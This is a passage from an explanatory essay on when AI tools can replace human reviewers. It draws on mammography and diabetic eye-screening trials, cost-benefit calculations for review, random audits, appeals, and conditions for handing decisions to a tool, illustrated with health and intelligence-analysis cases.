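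Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, and that the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, considers the bar to getting started "rather low". But a hospital that installs the software cannot assume that it will get the trial's results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. An update can therefore change which women's mammograms are read by a second radiologist.

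The same figures are a reason not to remove the last radiologist under the trial's rule. If the older version had cleared every Norwegian woman it did not give the highest score, it would have missed about 13 per cent of the cancers that screening found. A programme could instead let the tool clear only the women with the lowest scores, but a new trial would have to show that this was safe.

A tool may need adjusting when conditions change, even if its software stays the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's tool on 115,973 older mammograms from the NHS. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the tool cut reading time by 32 per cent and raised detection by 17.7 per cent. The researchers then ran the tool at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset its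 threshold because the new images differed too much from the older ones.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first tool allowed to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the tool produces either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months.

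The company behind the tool paid for the main trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The researchers compared the tool's results with independent specialists' grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. The tool found 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. The researchers had set minimums of 85 and 82.5 per cent in advance. At those rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had more than mild disease, the tool would find 87, miss 13 and send about 80 of the others to a specialist.

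A tool that misses 13 cases in 100 can still find more cases than specialists do, because many people with diabetes never have the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend. Suppose specialists would find 95 per cent of cases but see only half of the patients, while the tool, used in local clinics, reaches 90 per cent of them. Out of 100 cases, the specialists would find 47 or 48 and the tool 78. If nearly everyone already saw a specialist, switching to the tool would mean finding fewer cases.

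The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for a wrong diagnosis when a clinic uses the tool as intended. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic tools should do this. The clinic would still be responsible for its own failures, such as using the tool on unsuitable patients or ignoring a referral. This division is sensible because the company, unlike a family doctor, can change the software.

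### When does review pay?

Where a reviewer is available, an organisation can estimate whether review is worth the money. It is when:

**(errors caught − errors introduced) × loss per error > cost of review**

Suppose each error costs 10,000 and each review costs 20. The reviewer catches 30 per cent of the tool's errors, but spoils 0.3 per cent of all cases by overturning right answers. If the tool is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the reviewer corrects 0.6 per cent of cases, so review lowers the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. This saves an average of 30 per case, which is more than the review costs.

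| Tool's error rate | Caught, per 10,000 cases | Introduced | Gain per case | Gain after paying for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 120 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| 2% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 1% | 30 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 30 | −15 | −35 |

This reviewer's checks stop being worthwhile once the tool's error rate falls below about 1.7 per cent. At 1 per cent, the reviewer introduces as many errors as they catch, so higher stakes do not make review worthwhile. At 0.5 per cent, review does harm, and higher stakes increase that harm.

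The calculation changes if the errors differ in cost. Suppose the reviewer of the 1 per cent tool catches errors that would cost 50,000 each and introduces errors that cost 10,000 each. Review then saves an average of 150 per case and loses 30, which is well worth its cost of 20. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the tool can still be valuable if they prevent the worst mistakes.

Organisations can also review only some parts of a case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to review each field that a tool reads from a document. Review is worthwhile when the chance that the tool is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance of an error remaining after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. If *r* is 0.5 per cent, review costs 1 and a wrong postcode costs 20, the postcode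 is worth reviewing only if the tool is less than 94.5 per cent likely to be right. For an account number, where an error costs 1,000, the threshold is 99.4 per cent. A single confidence threshold for the whole document would waste effort on postcodes or let through wrong account numbers.

Checking a draft delays the reviewer's other work, and that delay counts in deciding whether the check is worthwhile. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that the busier reviewers are, the riskier a draft has to be to justify checking it. With the 2 per cent tool, review is no longer worthwhile if each check also causes delays elsewhere valued at more than 10.

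A thorough check can take more time than it saves. In an experiment with an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) set the time needed to check one line of a company's accounts at three minutes, and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes. If the check found every error, it would save time overall only when more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained one. If it found 30 per cent of errors, that threshold would rise to 15 per cent.

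The time needed for review matters most for structured analysis. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool saves time even with full review if checking is much faster than doing the work, as with copying figures from forms. When judging an answer takes nearly as long as producing it, full review leaves little or no saving. An agency that has already promised savings will then be tempted to shorten the review until it catches almost nothing.

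As tools improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for analysts to review every case. The remaining reasons are that someone must answer for decisions, that a rare error could be disastrous, and that people should be able to contest what happens to them.

### Can audits serve those purposes?

Checking a random sample thoroughly can give better evidence than checking everything quickly. Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to decide 100,000 claims a year. Quickly reviewing every claim at 20 each costs 2 million, while thoroughly investigating a random 1,000 at 200 each costs 200,000. If the investigators find ten errors, the tool's true error rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. That estimate gives a parliamentary committee a much better basis for questioning the agency than a quick sign-off on every claim would.

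The audit would directly correct only ten of about 1,000 errors, so it is mainly useful for finding their causes. Some causes are visible only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring tool that transcribes interviews less accurately for some applicants and then scores the transcripts. A recruiter who sees one garbled transcript can ignore the score and judge that applicant independently. Only someone comparing many applicants would see the pattern and know to stop the scoring.

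The sample has to include cases that the tool classifies as safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food benefits. If people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions would meet the target for payment errors, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect. If people also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 25 would meet it with an AI that flagged only 60 per cent of those detectable errors. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show how much people can miss when they check only the cases that the tool flags.

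Software could also audit every decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that running another copy of an AI system is cheap, and that the alternative is often no review at all. An AI auditor could look for inconsistent decisions and send the hard cases to people. It would be less useful if it missed the same things as the first tool, so the agency should plant known errors and count how many the auditor finds.

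Random audits are a poor defence against rare disasters. If one case in 100,000 is disastrous, a sample of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it. A reviewer who sees every case has a better chance in principle, but may not be alert after months without finding anything. Requiring a careful check before any drastic action, however high the tool's reported confidence, would be more effective. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by examining the original intelligence, and a rule could require that check before the aircraft took off.

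Audits also don't help someone whose wrongly refused claim is not in the sample, so that person needs a way to appeal. Appeals cannot replace audits, because people rarely complain about money they should not have received, and many who are wrongly refused never appeal. Together, audits and appeals could provide better accountability and a better way to contest decisions than a hurried review of every case.

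### Conditions for replacement

An organisation can defend letting a tool replace the analyst if it meets these conditions:

1. It has measured how often the tool makes each costly kind of error, on its own cases and with the version it will use. The results are at least as good as those of any other arrangement it could realistically provide.
2. People can correct errors before they do lasting harm.
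3. Auditors keep checking random cases, and someone has the power to stop the tool.
4. People affected by a decision know about it and can appeal to a person who can change it.
5. An owner pays for the harm that the tool's errors cause.

Making the vendor pay for a tool's errors gives it a reason to fix the tool. If a vendor pays 10,000 for each error, and a repair costing 500,000 would prevent 100 errors a year, the repair pays for itself in six months. If the victims bear the loss instead, the vendor may never make the repair.

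The second condition can be waived when waiting for a person would be worse. An airbag inflates without the driver's approval because a human reviewer would be far too slow, even though nobody can undo the inflation. When errors are irreversible, though, the organisation needs much stronger evidence that the tool is accurate.

Diabetic eye screening is a fairly easy test of these conditions, and the hidden chemical plant is a hard one.

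| Condition | Diabetic eye screening | Finding a hidden plant |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | Trial in ordinary clinics | Few known cases, and opponents who change their methods |
| Reversible errors | Usually, through yearly tests | Not if the report leads to an attack |
| Monitoring | Specialists can regrade a sample of images | The truth may never emerge |
| Appeal to a person | The patient can see a specialist | The people affected do not know about the report |
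| An owner who pays | The company accepts liability | Nobody could fully compensate the victims of a war |

A tool can replace the analyst in eye screening only if clinics check that it works on their own patients and cameras, and make sure that people return the following year. The second test would catch some of the 13 patients in 100 whom the first one missed, but perhaps not those with an unusual form of the disease that the tool regularly overlooks. Anyone who notices a change in their sight should see a specialist, whatever the tool reported.

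The assessment of the plant fails most of the conditions. Human analysts would fail several of them too, because they also rarely learn the truth and cannot undo an attack. But a minister can question an analyst about the overhaul announcement, ask for a second opinion from someone with different sources and delay the attack. The agency should keep analysts responsible for the assessment at least until it has tested the tool on old cases, including deliberate deceptions, and found it more accurate than the analysts.

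The agency could hand over parts of the job much sooner. Translators can check a sample of the tool's translations, and editors can check whether it correctly spots missing sources in a draft. The agency could even let a tool write a daily digest of foreign newspapers without review, as long as the digest was clearly labelled and linked to the original articles. Someone might copy a sentence from the digest into a proposal to board a ship, so whoever plans such an operation should have to read the original article first.
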